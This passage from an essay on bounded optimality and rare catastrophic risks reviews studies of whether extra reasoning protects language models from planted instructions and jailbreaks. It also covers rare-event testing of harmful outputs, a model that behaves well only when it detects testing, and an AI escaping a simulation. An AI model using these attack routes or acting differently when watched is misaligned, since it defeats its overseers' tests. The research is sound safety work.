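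The model handles other decisions through memory. In its learning version, each experience strengthens the association between an action and its outcome in proportion to how far the outcome differed from what the agent expected. A single terrible experience can then come to mind as readily as thousands of ordinary ones. But all associations start at zero, so an outcome the agent has never experienced never comes to mind. If a hazard has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring on each run, an agent has less than a 10% chance of encountering it in 100,000 runs. An agent destroyed by its first encounter with the hazard cannot learn from it.

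A designer can instead supply a list of hazards or a simulator that generates them, but no choice of q helps with a hazard the simulator can't produce. The program also needs roughly correct probabilities. If the true probability is 10⁻⁶ and L is 100,000, but the program uses 10⁻⁸, the hazard's share of the samples falls from 91% to 9% and the program omits a check it should keep. How to estimate the probability of an event that hasn't been observed is a separate problem.

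### Thinking longer only after a warning

A program can also vary how long it computes. The value of a computation is the expected utility of the action the agent would choose afterward, minus the expected utility of the action it would choose now, minus the utility lost to the delay. A computation that can't change the action is never worth the delay. Lieder and colleagues leave the number of samples fixed, but cite Hay, Russell and others (2012) as a basis for choosing it rationally.

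In the running example, a quick test can let the program skip the full check about 99% of the time. Suppose the test lowers utility by only 0.0001 and gives a warning in 90% of hazardous cases and 1% of ordinary ones. After a warning, the probability of the hazard is about 9 × 10⁻⁵, so the full check prevents an expected loss of 0.09. This exceeds 0.01, so the program should run the check. Without a warning, the check would prevent an expected loss of only about 0.0001, so the program should skip it.

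The combination prevents an expected loss of 0.0009 per run. The quick test and the occasional full check each reduce expected utility by 0.0001, leaving a net gain of 0.0007 over the plain program. If the machine can run this fourth program, the bounded-optimal program is no longer the plain one but this one, with an expected utility of about 0.9997. The hazard still causes the full loss in the 10% of cases that the quick test misses.

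The saving depends on whether the hazard looks different from ordinary situations. If the quick test gave warnings equally often in hazardous and ordinary situations, a warning would leave the probability at 10⁻⁶, and the full check would still not be worth running. The quick test also runs every time, so in this example it would not be worth running if it lowered utility by more than 0.0008.

### Prepared responses

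Even after a perfect warning, an agent may not have time to work out what to do, for example if that takes ten steps and the loss occurs at the third. The designer can instead work out the response in advance and store it as a rule, such as "if the pressure exceeds this limit, close the valve". The running agent then only has to check the condition and carry out the stored action. Emergency manuals like the one at Fukushima serve the same purpose for people.

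Preparation moves most of the computation from the agent to the designer, who does it once. The agent must still run the trigger test each time and handle any false alarms. In the running example, pL is 0.001, so a trigger test that lowers utility by 0.0005 is worth including if the stored response always works. Stored responses also take up memory. If a machine can't hold all of them, the bounded-optimal program keeps those that prevent the largest expected loss for the space they use.

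A stored response is less flexible than deliberation because it fits only the situations the designer foresaw. Stopping, for example, may be the wrong response to a new hazard that resembles a known one. A program can combine the two by acting on the stored response at once and using the time this gains to work out something better.

### Does more computation make language models more robust?

Reasoning language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers can let them spend more of this inference-time computation. Several experiments since 2025 have tested whether the extra computation protects models against attacks, such as instructions hidden in a web page. Every trial contains an attack, so the results provide evidence about r, the share of hazards that a check catches, but not about p or L.

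Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested attacks on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, which they had not trained against those attacks. In one task, the models had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked block of text, which the attacker filled with examples giving the answer 42. For any fixed strength of attack, the attack's success rate tended towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. The same happened in most tests with instructions planted on websites.

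The rate didn't fall this way when the rules were ambiguous, because the attacker could usually rephrase a harmful request until answering it was arguably allowed. Zaremba and colleagues also had 40 human testers attack o1-preview at five levels of computation. A successful attack took 11.0 attempts on average at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, but the three levels in between hardly differed. These averages are fairly uncertain because each is based on only 20 successful prompts.

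*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in openly available models. Raising QwQ-32B's reasoning limit from 100 to 16,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) increased the share of planted instructions it ignored from about 35% to about 75%. Refusals of openly harmful requests hardly changed. For planted instructions, r rises by about 0.4, so the longer reasoning is worthwhile if 0.4 · pL exceeds the utility lost by allowing up to 160 times as many tokens in every run.

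The longer reasoning also contained more unsafe material. If an attacker can read the reasoning, a secret that appears there has leaked even if the final answer omits it. When such material was counted as a failure, another model's robustness to planted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20% as the limit rose. Wu, Xiang and colleagues add that the practical danger depends on what the attacker wants.

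Extra computation seems to help only if the model already interprets the attacked input reasonably well. On images that attackers had altered slightly to cause errors, a version of o1 still failed 39% of the time at the highest level of computation tested, down from 46% initially. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) compared image-reading models with different amounts of training on such attacks. An instruction to ignore text in an image made the best-trained model much harder to attack, but didn't protect the untrained one. Utility-weighted sampling has a similar difficulty, because a program has to be able to represent a hazard before it can usefully think about it.

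Results from 2026 are mixed. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* found that more reasoning effort helped OpenAI's open models recognise harmful aims scattered through long texts, though they still gave some unsafe answers. In *Safety Paradox*, longer reasoning protected several leading models inconsistently or made them more vulnerable, though OpenAI's models did better. *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* found that models were more vulnerable to adversarial inputs when reasoning was on. *Climbing the Hill* tested GPT-5.6-Terra, a recent OpenAI model, against an attacker trained by trial and error. The attacker succeeded 19.4% of the time at low reasoning effort and 17.6% at high effort, a much smaller improvement than in the arithmetic tests.

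Zaremba and colleagues suggest using more computation where the stakes are high. Models don't do this reliably on their own. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) compared how long models reasoned about software repairs with how serious a mistake would be. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned only 20.5% longer on high-consequence tasks than on low-consequence ones, and some other models showed no useful relationship between reasoning length and consequences. The paper proposes a separate scheduler that takes consequences into account. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026), which included tests that changed the point values of exam questions, also reports that models divide a shared budget poorly across questions.

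Training can improve how a program allocates its computation, but the allocation is usually based on difficulty rather than stakes. *When2Think* (2026) cut the average reasoning on easy mathematics problems from 1,199 tokens to 619 while keeping accuracy at 95.8%, and kept more reasoning for hard problems. A program trained this way could spend very little computation on an easy decision with catastrophic consequences.

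Attackers can also exploit whatever determines how long a model thinks. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini reason less, which made it easier to attack. Forcing a model to reason for longer doesn't fully solve this, because at all but the lowest level of computation, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical ones. In those cases, the models had apparently become stuck in unproductive loops.

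## If the probabilities and losses are right, is dropping the protection a mistake?

The plain program in the running example goes without a check that would use up ten times as much utility as it saves on average. A designer can defend this choice with a short argument:

- The utility function counts the whole loss that the hazard causes.
- The probabilities are right.
- Only expected utility matters when choosing between programs.
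- So the program with the highest expected utility is the right choice, even if it leaves out the check.

Designers often get the probabilities of rare events wrong, but suppose that one in a million is exactly right. Anyone who still thinks dropping the protection is a mistake must believe either that the utility function leaves out part of the loss or that something besides expected utility matters.

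In some settings neither denial is plausible. Suppose the program runs a million times, the hazard strikes independently across runs, and a loss of 1,000 units doesn't affect later runs. Leaving out the check saves 10,000 units in total, so the plain program ends up behind only if the hazard strikes at least 11 times. On average it strikes once, and the probability of 11 or more strikes is about one in 100 million, so a designer who insisted on the check would almost certainly end up worse off.

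### A loss that ends the series

That case assumes that each run starts afresh, as do the cases in which Russell and Subramanian prove particular programs optimal. They divide the agent's work into episodes, such as sorting one letter, and each episode ends with an action that resets the environment to a random starting state. The utility of the whole history is the sum of the episodes' utilities, so a program that does better on average in one episode does better over all of them. This makes the proofs manageable. Because the environment resets, a mistake such as putting a letter in the wrong bin lowers the total but can't affect later episodes.

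Suppose instead that the hazard destroys an unprotected agent. Each normal episode is worth 1 without the check and 0.99 with it. If the hazard strikes the plain program, that episode and all later ones are worth 0, with no separate loss of 1,000. The checking program stops safely and continues to the next episode. Over N episodes, the plain program's expected total is about (1 − e^(−pN))/p, and the checking program's is about 0.99N.

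| Episodes | Plain program | Checking program |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 999.5 | 990 |
| 20,000 | 19,801 | 19,800 |
| 100,000 | 95,163 | 99,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 632,120 | 989,999 |
| 10,000,000 | 999,954 | 9,899,990 |

The checking program has the higher expected total from about 20,000 episodes on. Over a million episodes, the plain program has a 63% chance of being destroyed. Its expected total never exceeds a million, however long the series, because it survives only about a million episodes on average.

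The condition pL > c still applies here, but L is now the value of everything that would have come later. With p = 10⁻⁶ and c = 0.01, the check is worth running only while more than about 10,000 episodes remain. A program that could count episodes would do best to stop checking at that point, which over a million episodes would gain it about 50 units compared with checking throughout.

Leaving out the check for a long series of this kind is a mistake, and it comes from the value the designer entered for L. That value is wrong because the designer scored each episode separately, although the episodes are not independent. Russell and Subramanian's general definition can express the correct value, because its utility function applies to whole histories. Maximising expected utility over whole series keeps the check.

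### Many copies of one program

A similar error can arise when many machines run the same program, because one hazard may defeat every copy at once. Suppose a thousand machines run the plain program. If each independently has a one-in-a-million chance of meeting a hazard in a given round, the expected number of failures per round is 0.001. The expected number is the same if a single hazard strikes all of them with that probability. If total harm is proportional to the number of failures, expected utility is also the same in both cases, and the best program omits the check.

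Total harm often grows faster than that. If one pumping station fails, its neighbours can supply the water, but if every station fails, none can. Suppose that n simultaneous failures cause a loss of 1,000 × n². Running the check on all thousand machines lowers utility by 10 per round. It prevents an expected loss of only about 1 if the hazards are independent, but 1,000 if the hazard is common, because a common hazard carries a one-in-a-million chance of losing a billion. Under this assumption, the check is worth running against a common hazard whenever there are more than ten copies.

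A designer who studies only one machine would record L = 1,000 and miss this. As with irreversible losses, the remedy is to apply the utility function to the whole history, including what happens to the other copies.

This remedy isn't available if harm is proportional to the number of failures. If a million copies of the plain program each run once and face independent hazards, they will almost certainly do better in total than a million copies of the checking program. If they share a single hazard, there is a one-in-a-million chance of losing a billion units at once. The expected total is 998,999 units in both cases, so someone who thinks the shared hazard calls for more protection must deny that only expected utility matters.

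### Why only the average?

One common reason for maximising an average is that it works well in the long run. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* sets out the argument that if an agent faces the same decision many times, with independent results, the average result will almost certainly come close to the expected value. Zhao's *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* argues that people should consider the whole series of decisions to which a choice belongs. All but the most risk-averse would then prefer always to choose the option with the highest expected value.

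Both arguments depend on a long series of separate results. A hazard that strikes every copy of the agent at once gives one result, however many copies there are, and a hazard that destroys the agent ends the series.

Another defence starts from the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who showed that if a person's preferences between risky options satisfy certain conditions, there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the options as the person does. Utilities obtained this way already reflect the designer's attitude to risk, so the claim that only expected utility matters is true by construction. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, note that some philosophers define how much better one outcome is than another in this way. But if −1,000 measures damage, such as the number of people harmed, the designer needs a further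 reason to care only about the average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists risk aversion and unbounded value among four major challenges to the view that expected utility theory covers all rational preferences.

### Chichilnisky's axioms

Chichilnisky (2000), in *An axiomatic approach to choice under uncertainty with catastrophic risks*, argues that expected utility is unsuitable for catastrophes because it is insensitive to rare events. She calls a criterion insensitive to small-probability events if, whenever it ranks option x above option y, there is some threshold ε such that x stays above y however one changes the outcomes in states with a total probability below ε.

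Her proof that expected utility has this property assumes that utilities are bounded. Let K be the largest absolute value a utility can have, and let g be the difference in expected utility between the two options. Changing the outcomes in states with a total probability of ε shifts each expected utility by at most 2Kε, so the ranking cannot reverse if 4Kε is less than g. In the running example, g is 0.009. If K is 1,000, the ranking holds for any ε below 2.25 in a million. The hazard's probability is lower than that, so no result in the hazardous environment could give the checking program the higher expected utility.

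Chichilnisky proposes three axioms instead. A criterion should vary continuously (and linearly) with the utilities, it should be sensitive to events of low probability, and it should be sensitive to events of high probability. She shows that any such criterion has the form

W(x) = λ · (expected utility of x) + (1 − λ) · Φ(x),

with λ strictly between 0 and 1. The term Φ puts all its weight on events of vanishing probability. If the states are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, for example, Φ can be the limit that the utilities approach as the numbers increase.

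An expected-utility theorist can reply that the threshold in her proof depends on K and on the two options. If K is 100,000, the threshold falls to 2.25 in 100 million, and a hazard with a probability of one in a million can reverse the ranking, as it does when L is 100,000. There is no single probability below which an event can never affect an expected-utility comparison.

The new criterion also does little for a hazard with a definite probability. In the running example, no state has a probability below one in a million, so if the threshold is smaller than that, there are no states whose results can be changed. Every criterion then counts as insensitive, even one that depends only on the worst result. When there are infinitely many numbered states, Φ depends only on the limit of their results, so it gives no extra weight to a hazard with a probability of one in a million.

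Some of Chichilnisky's examples suggest that the real problem is the utility function. She points out that losing all of the United States' irrigation water and agricultural produce would reduce its gross domestic product by at most about 2.5%. Gross domestic product leaves out most of the harm, which is a reason to measure the loss some other way. In another example, an electricity company wants to maximise expected output and minimise the probability of a blackout. If the company adds these aims together with fixed weights, it gets an ordinary expected utility in which every blackout carries a fixed penalty.

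### Weighting risk separately

Chichilnisky also discusses a well-known pattern of choices named after the economist Maurice Allais. In an experiment she cites, at least 65% of participants made both of these choices:

- They preferred a certain $2,400 to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing.
- They preferred a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400.

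No utility function allows both preferences, because preferring the certain $2,400 requires 0.34·u(2,400) to be greater than 0.33·u(2,500) + 0.01·u(0), and preferring the 33% chance of $2,500 requires the reverse. People seem to care more about a small chance of getting nothing when they could have had a guaranteed gain.

The philosopher Lara Buchak developed risk-weighted expected utility to allow for preferences like these. As Beckstead and Thomas explain, her theory keeps the utilities but transforms the probabilities with a risk function r, which increases from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. For an option with two possible outcomes, where q is the probability of the better one, the value is

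u(worse) + r(q) · [u(better) − u(worse)].

If r(q) = q, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(q) is lower than q, the worse outcome gets more weight than its probability.

Let w = 1 − r(0.999999), the weight that the hazardous environment receives in the running example. The plain program is then worth 1 − 1,001w and the checking program 0.99 − w. The designer should keep the check if wL > c, so the hazard needs more than ten times its real weight. A risk function of q² only doubles the weight, which isn't enough. With q¹¹ the check stays, but this designer would also value an even chance of 1,000 units, or else nothing, at less than 0.5. A function that bends mainly near certainty avoids that result. One example is r(q) = 1 − 0.99(1 − q) − 0.01√(1 − q), which keeps the check but values an even chance of 1 at 0.498. The theory therefore allows the check but doesn't require it. The answer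 depends on how much the designer minds risk. (Conditional value at risk and exponential utility, which engineers use more often, also have a parameter for this.)

The usual expected-utility reply is that a designer who minds the disaster that much should give it a lower utility. With −11,000 instead of −1,000, the designer would keep the check. But lowering the utility doesn't capture the difference between hazards that strike each run separately and one that strikes them all together. Suppose a designer uses q¹¹ to value the total from a million independent runs. The plain program scores about 997,000 and the checking program about 990,000, so even this very risk-averse designer would omit the check, much as Zhao argues. If one hazard strikes a million copies together, there is effectively a single draw, and the same designer would keep the check.

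Expected utility treats these cases alike unless a million simultaneous failures are worse than a million separate ones. If they are worse, the designer should include the difference in the utility function. If they aren't, Buchak's theory still permits extra caution about the common hazard, and the long-run arguments don't rebut it. This seems to be the best argument against the view that only expected utility matters. For independent, recoverable losses, the argument for omitting the check remains strong.

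### When tiny probabilities decide everything

If losses have no upper limit, maximizing expected utility can lead to too much protection. In the running example, a hazard with a probability of 10⁻³⁰ justifies the check if the loss exceeds 10²⁸. If no check is available, the idle program has higher expected utility than the plain one once the loss exceeds about 10³⁰. A designer who can imagine a large enough disaster can therefore justify any amount of protection, or never switching the machine on.

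The expected loss may not even be finite. Suppose there are infinitely many hazards, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and losses of 2, 4, 8 and so on. Each adds 1 to the expected loss, so the total is infinite. Protecting against the first ten still leaves an infinite expected loss, so expected utility can't rank this protection above having none. This is the St Petersburg gamble, an old puzzle about a game with an infinite expected payoff, with losses in place of winnings.

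Beckstead and Thomas show that the difficulty doesn't depend on expected utility. In their story, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for ten years with a probability of 0.999, then for 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each exchange seems worthwhile because it multiplies the reward by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 exchanges, the person has a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with a probability below 10⁻²¹, and almost certainly dies that night.

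Every theory therefore has one of three uncomfortable results. Under a reckless theory, an agent should give up any certain good for a tiny chance of a large enough one. Under a timid theory, an agent should sometimes refuse a slightly lower probability of a reward, however much larger the reward becomes. Under any other theory, A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

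The same choice arises for losses. A reckless designer would accept a large certain loss to avoid an arbitrarily small chance of a sufficiently greater one. A timid designer would sometimes accept any increase in the size of a possible disaster, however large, to make it slightly less likely. Buchak's theory doesn't avoid this choice, because any positive weight multiplied by a large enough loss exceeds any fixed amount.

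### Ignoring them

Some philosophers propose treating sufficiently small probabilities as zero. Bradley Monton defends this view by arguing that people live only once and make too few decisions for extreme gains and losses to average out. Wilkinson accepts that this argument has some force when a person's own life is at stake. He finds it less convincing in ethics, because how well the world goes depends on the separate decisions of a great many people. If they all maximise expected value, even very unlikely bets will eventually succeed.

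A widely used program also makes far more decisions than any person, which supports Wilkinson's reply. But copies that all fail in the same situation don't provide independent results, so Monton's point still applies to them.

The philosopher Nicholas Smith's reason for ignoring tiny probabilities is closer to bounded optimality. As Wilkinson describes it, real agents have limited time and computing power, so they can't assign exact probabilities to everything. Any rule for them must tolerate small errors, including treating a tiny probability as zero. Wilkinson objects that a rule allowing such errors would need a margin of error too. If an agent may ignore probabilities below ε, it may also ignore those below 2ε, then 3ε, and eventually all of them. Bounded optimality doesn't need Smith's rule, because c already includes the time and computing power spent thinking about a hazard.

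Thresholds also have practical problems. A designer who ignores any probability below one in 100,000 would omit the check in the running example even if L were a trillion, because the hazard's probability in a single run is below the threshold. Over a million runs, the chance of at least one strike is 63%, far above the threshold. The result therefore depends on whether the designer applies the threshold to a single run or to the whole period of use. It can also depend on how finely the designer divides the outcomes. Beckstead and Thomas point out that with a detailed enough description, every outcome may fall below the threshold.

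They repair this by ignoring only the extreme ends of the range of outcomes, except to break ties. Even then, creating one life with a probability just above the threshold counts as better than creating 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below it. In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) adds that agents who exclude unlikely states become indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one. A designer who ignores a one-in-a-million hazard would see no benefit in reducing it to one in a billion, even if the reduction were free.

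Wilkinson thinks the reckless conclusion, which he calls fanaticism, is more plausible than the alternatives. His main example is a choice between saving one life for certain and funding research with a tiny chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible. He admits that preferring the research seems absurd, but doubts that intuitions about small probabilities are reliable. He cites a study in which jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when its false-positive rate was one in 100 as when it was one in a million.

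### What a bound on utility changes

A designer can keep expected utility and still avoid recklessness by limiting how low utility can go. Beckstead and Thomas note that, in expected utility theory, being timid about losses amounts to having such a limit. If no loss can exceed B, then a check that lowers utility by c isn't worth running against hazards less likely than c/B, just as with the cap on a company's losses. Unlike Monton's threshold, this one falls as c falls, so a check with c = 0 is always worth having. The bound also keeps the sum finite when there are infinitely many hazards. Russell and Subramanian remark in passing that utility values have a finite range, so a constant penalty for delay can only be an approximation.

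But a finite range can still be enormous. If B is 10³⁰, a hazard with a probability of 10⁻³⁰ can determine whether the machine should be switched on. To prevent this, the designer needs a much smaller B, but then utility barely distinguishes among the worst disasters. Suppose that 10 million deaths have a utility of −900 and 8 billion deaths a utility of −1,000. An 89% chance of killing 8 billion people then has an expected utility of −890, which is better than the −900 for certainly killing 10 million. Beckstead and Thomas regard this kind of risk-seeking as especially implausible, and they doubt that further suffering matters less when there is already a lot of it.

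A bound on losses also makes the ranking of programs depend on the scale of the utilities. If L is 100,000 and c is 0.01, the check is worth running because pL is 0.1. Multiplying every utility by 1,000 shouldn't change this. But if no loss can exceed a million, pL becomes only 1 while c becomes 10, so the best program omits the check. Wilkinson considers such reversals unacceptable when the numbers measure moral value. He also objects that a bound can make the right choice depend on events it doesn't affect, such as how well life went in ancient Egypt, because these events determine how close the total value is to the limit.

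All of these positions have serious drawbacks, but the disagreement matters mainly for hazards far less likely than one in a million. In public policy, US courts have sometimes allowed agencies to treat small, uncertain risks as zero. In *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, Phillips-Robins (2022) takes an intermediate position. He proposes that agencies stop ignoring risks merely because they fall below an arbitrary threshold, but he also warns them not to rely only on expected values that combine very low probabilities with extremely large losses. He asks them to justify such decisions in words as well as numbers.

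## What can a designer know about a hazard that almost never occurs?

The case for leaving out the check assumed that the designer knows the hazard's probability is one in a million. In practice, the designer has to estimate it from training data, tests or an analysis of the program. The designer can learn a lot from these sources about common situations but very little about rare ones. A program can meet a strict guarantee on average performance and pass a long series of tests, yet fail disastrously when the hazard occurs.

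### What near-optimality permits

Theorems about learning usually promise a program within ε of the best one, meaning that its expected utility is at most ε lower. Let d(E) be the amount by which the program falls short of the best one in environment E. The guarantee is then

Σ p(E) · d(E) ≤ ε.

Suppose the two programs do equally well except in one environment of probability p. The sum then has only one nonzero term, p · d, so the shortfall d can be as large as ε/p. With ε = 0.001 and p = 10⁻⁶, d can reach 1,000, about the whole loss in the running example.

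The shortfall can be even larger if the program slightly outperforms the best one in ordinary conditions. Suppose the hazard causes a loss of 11,000. The check then prevents an expected loss of 0.011 but lowers utility by 0.01, so the checking program is bounded-optimal. The plain program is only 0.001 worse on average, so it meets the guarantee, but it loses 11,000 when the hazard strikes.

Russell and Subramanian prove a guarantee of this kind for agents that learn from experience. A learning algorithm observes training episodes and produces one decision procedure for each possible running time. It also estimates each procedure's quality, which is the average reward from following its advice. A second algorithm then arranges the procedures in the sequence that looks best according to these estimates. If each learned procedure is within ε of the best one with the same running time, and each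 quality estimate is within ε_q of the truth, the resulting program l satisfies

V(l_opt) − V(l) ≤ ε + 2ε_q.

This holds with probability greater than 1 − m(δ + δ_q), where m is the number of procedures in the optimal program l_opt, δ is the probability that a learned procedure misses its bound, and δ_q is the probability that an estimate does. The error ε_q counts twice because the algorithm may underestimate the value of the best available sequence and overestimate the value of the one it picks.

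The theorem assumes very little about what a good procedure looks like, but it limits only the average shortfall. A central step in the proof is that the error in a sequence's value is a weighted average of the errors in its procedures' qualities, and each quality is already an average over episodes. With ε = 0.0004 and ε_q = 0.0003, the limit on the average shortfall is 0.001, which again permits a shortfall of 1,000 in a one-in-a-million environment.

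Severe hazards also make the estimates harder to obtain. Russell and Subramanian rely on Chernoff–Hoeffding bounds, standard inequalities that limit how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. The required sample size grows with the square of the range of possible utilities. To estimate an average to within 0.001 with 95% confidence, the designer needs about 1.8 million episodes if utilities lie between 0 and 1, and about 1.8 trillion if they lie between −1,000 and 1, as in the running example. Inequalities that also use the variance reduce this to about 10 million. But almost all the variance comes from the hazard, so the designer would need to know p and L beforehand.

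### How many clean tests are enough?

If a program fails with probability p in each run, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn). This falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so after n clean runs the designer can say with 95% confidence that p is below 3/n. Showing at this confidence level that p is below 10⁻⁵ takes 300,000 clean runs, and showing that it is below 10⁻⁶ takes three million. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n. If the designer then changes the program, the earlier runs don't count as tests of the new version.

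In the running example, leaving out the check is right if p is below c/L. Justifying the omission therefore takes about 3L/c clean runs.

| Loss L | Highest p at which omitting the check is right | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million |
| 100,000 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million |

The worse the hazard, the more tests the designer needs before ignoring it. Testing in the real world is also dangerous, because if the hazard's probability is 10⁻⁶ per run, it has a 95% chance of occurring at least once in three million runs.

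With fewer tests, a wide range of values remains possible. After 10,000 clean runs, p could be anything up to 0.0003, so a loss of 1,000 could add up to 0.3 to the expected loss. A designer who treats all these values as possible is using a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that the observed frequency of very rare events is almost always zero, so it can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

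Butler and Finelli (1993) made the original argument about life-critical software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A typical requirement for such software, in aircraft for example, is a failure rate of about one per billion hours. By the arithmetic above, showing this with 95% confidence takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would still need about 340 years.

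Butler and Finelli also examined a popular way around the problem, in which separate teams write several versions of a program and the system follows the majority. Suppose each of three versions fails once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, two of them will fail in the same hour about three times in ten billion hours, which is well within the requirement. But the designer has to show that the failures are independent, and measuring such a low rate of joint failure takes as much testing as before. Butler and Finelli concluded that statistical testing can't establish reliability at this level, even if a program is that reliable.

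A short test of a language model can miss harmful answers that the model gives only rarely. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most probable answer, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them when it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

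An automated judge decided which answers were harmful. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, then with 10,000 answers per request, about 63% of requests would appear to have produced a harmful answer. The much lower figure for Olmo suggests that the judge made fewer mistakes than that, at least on Olmo's answers.

### When deployment differs from the tests

The bound of 3/n applies only to the distribution that produced the test runs. If no environment is more than k times as likely in deployment as in testing, the bound for deployment is 3k/n. With k = 100, showing that p is below 10⁻⁶ takes 300 million clean runs. If the tests leave out an environment that can occur in deployment, no number of runs is enough.

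This kind of change can reverse the right decision about the check. If a hazard with L = 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ in testing but 10⁻⁴ in deployment, its expected loss rises from 0.001 to 0.1. Leaving out the check then loses 0.09 per run instead of gaining 0.009.

Attackers cause such shifts deliberately by looking for inputs that make a program fail. But Angell and colleagues found that even small changes to the wording of a request, made without hostile intent, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

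Wu and Hilton discuss a harder case, in which a model behaves well only when it detects signs that it is being tested. They suggest defining an input distribution wide enough to give every possible deployment input some probability, then estimating how often the model would do something catastrophic on inputs drawn from it. That makes k finite, but k may be enormous. Plain sampling would then be hopeless, and the designer would need a method that can estimate extremely small probabilities.

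### Searching for failures

Testers who know what a hazard looks like can include it on purpose. If one test in 100 contains the hazard, 300 tests have a 95% chance of including it at least once. It would take three million tests drawn from the real distribution to have the same chance.

The post *Online Learning 2* develops an idea of Jessica Taylor's into a theorem about rare catastrophes. A learner must choose one of several programs. On every input, each program has a reward and a risk of catastrophe, and its payoff is the reward minus risk/τ, where τ is the designer's tolerance for risk. With τ = 10⁻⁶, a catastrophe that is certain to happen subtracts a million from the payoff. If the learner samples inputs from the deployment distribution, payoffs can vary by about 1/τ, and the number of samples needed grows with the square of this range.

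The learner can instead draw inputs from a guessed distribution over the inputs on which each program is dangerous. The correct distribution is the deployment distribution conditional on a catastrophe. The guess can differ from it, but must give every input at least 1/a of its correct probability, for some known number a. If the samples are then weighted by importance sampling to correct for the guess, no single sample can count for more than a times the program's average risk.

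This lets the learner cap the penalty for catastrophes without losing the guarantee. The post proves that any program close to optimal under the capped penalty is also close to optimal under the original one. The number of samples then depends on a instead of 1/τ. For τ = 10⁻⁶ and a = 100, the learner needs about 100 million times fewer samples, ignoring constant factors.

The theorem needs strong assumptions:

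- At least one of the programs carries no risk of catastrophe.
- The learner knows the deployment distribution.
- The guess is good enough for every program, including programs whose failures nobody has seen.
- Catastrophes during the search do no harm, because they are simulated or because people only evaluate the proposed action.

The post acknowledges that these conditions are hard to meet, especially the one about the guess, and that the procedure would fail if an AI system could escape the simulation.

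It is difficult to guess which situations will make a reliable program fail, because there are few past failures to learn from. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a model to predict failures using weaker versions of the same agent, which failed more often. They then tested the final agent in the situations where the model predicted failure was most likely. In simulated driving and the control of a simulated humanoid, this method found failures and estimated their frequency several orders of magnitude faster than plain sampling. It works only if the final agent fails in situations similar to those in which the weaker versions failed.

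Angell and colleagues apply the same principle to language models. They alter a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) to make it unsafe, sample answers from this altered version, and reweight them to estimate how often the original model would give them. The estimates agree with those from plain sampling but need 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

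A search can miss failures without any visible sign. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes under-coverage, where the altered model rarely produces some kinds of failure that the original produces. Suppose the original fails in a particular way once in 10,000 answers and the altered model once in a million. A test of 1,000 answers from the altered model will almost certainly miss this failure, so the estimate will be too low. If the failure does appear, it gets a weight of 100 and the estimate jumps.

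In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, not the altered one, and repeatedly move the sampling budget to partial answers that seem more likely to end in failure. This still requires some way of recognising those partial answers.

Developers can then train the program on the failures they find, a method called adversarial training. Wu and Hilton note that protection against failures found by one search method generally carries over poorly to failures found by another. Testers also learn more from a search about what happens in a hazard than about how often the hazard occurs. If they put a tsunami into a simulator, they learn whether the plant survives it, but they have to get the probability of a tsunami from another source.

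### Extrapolating from near misses

A designer may be able to predict failures from how close the program has come to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) base such predictions on elicitation probabilities. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that the model's answer to it shows a particular unwanted behaviour. A query that has produced only safe answers may still have a small positive probability, which the designer can estimate from repeated answers or calculate from the probabilities the model assigns to words.

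Jones and colleagues study how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of queries. Using a result from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with maxima, they assume that the negative logarithm of this probability follows a power law. Suppose the worst of 100 queries typically has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴, so the exponent shrinks by a third. If it shrinks by a third with every further tenfold increase, the worst of 10,000 queries will have a probability of about 0.002 and the worst of 100,000 about 0.017. In practice, they fit the curve to the ten highest values in the test set.

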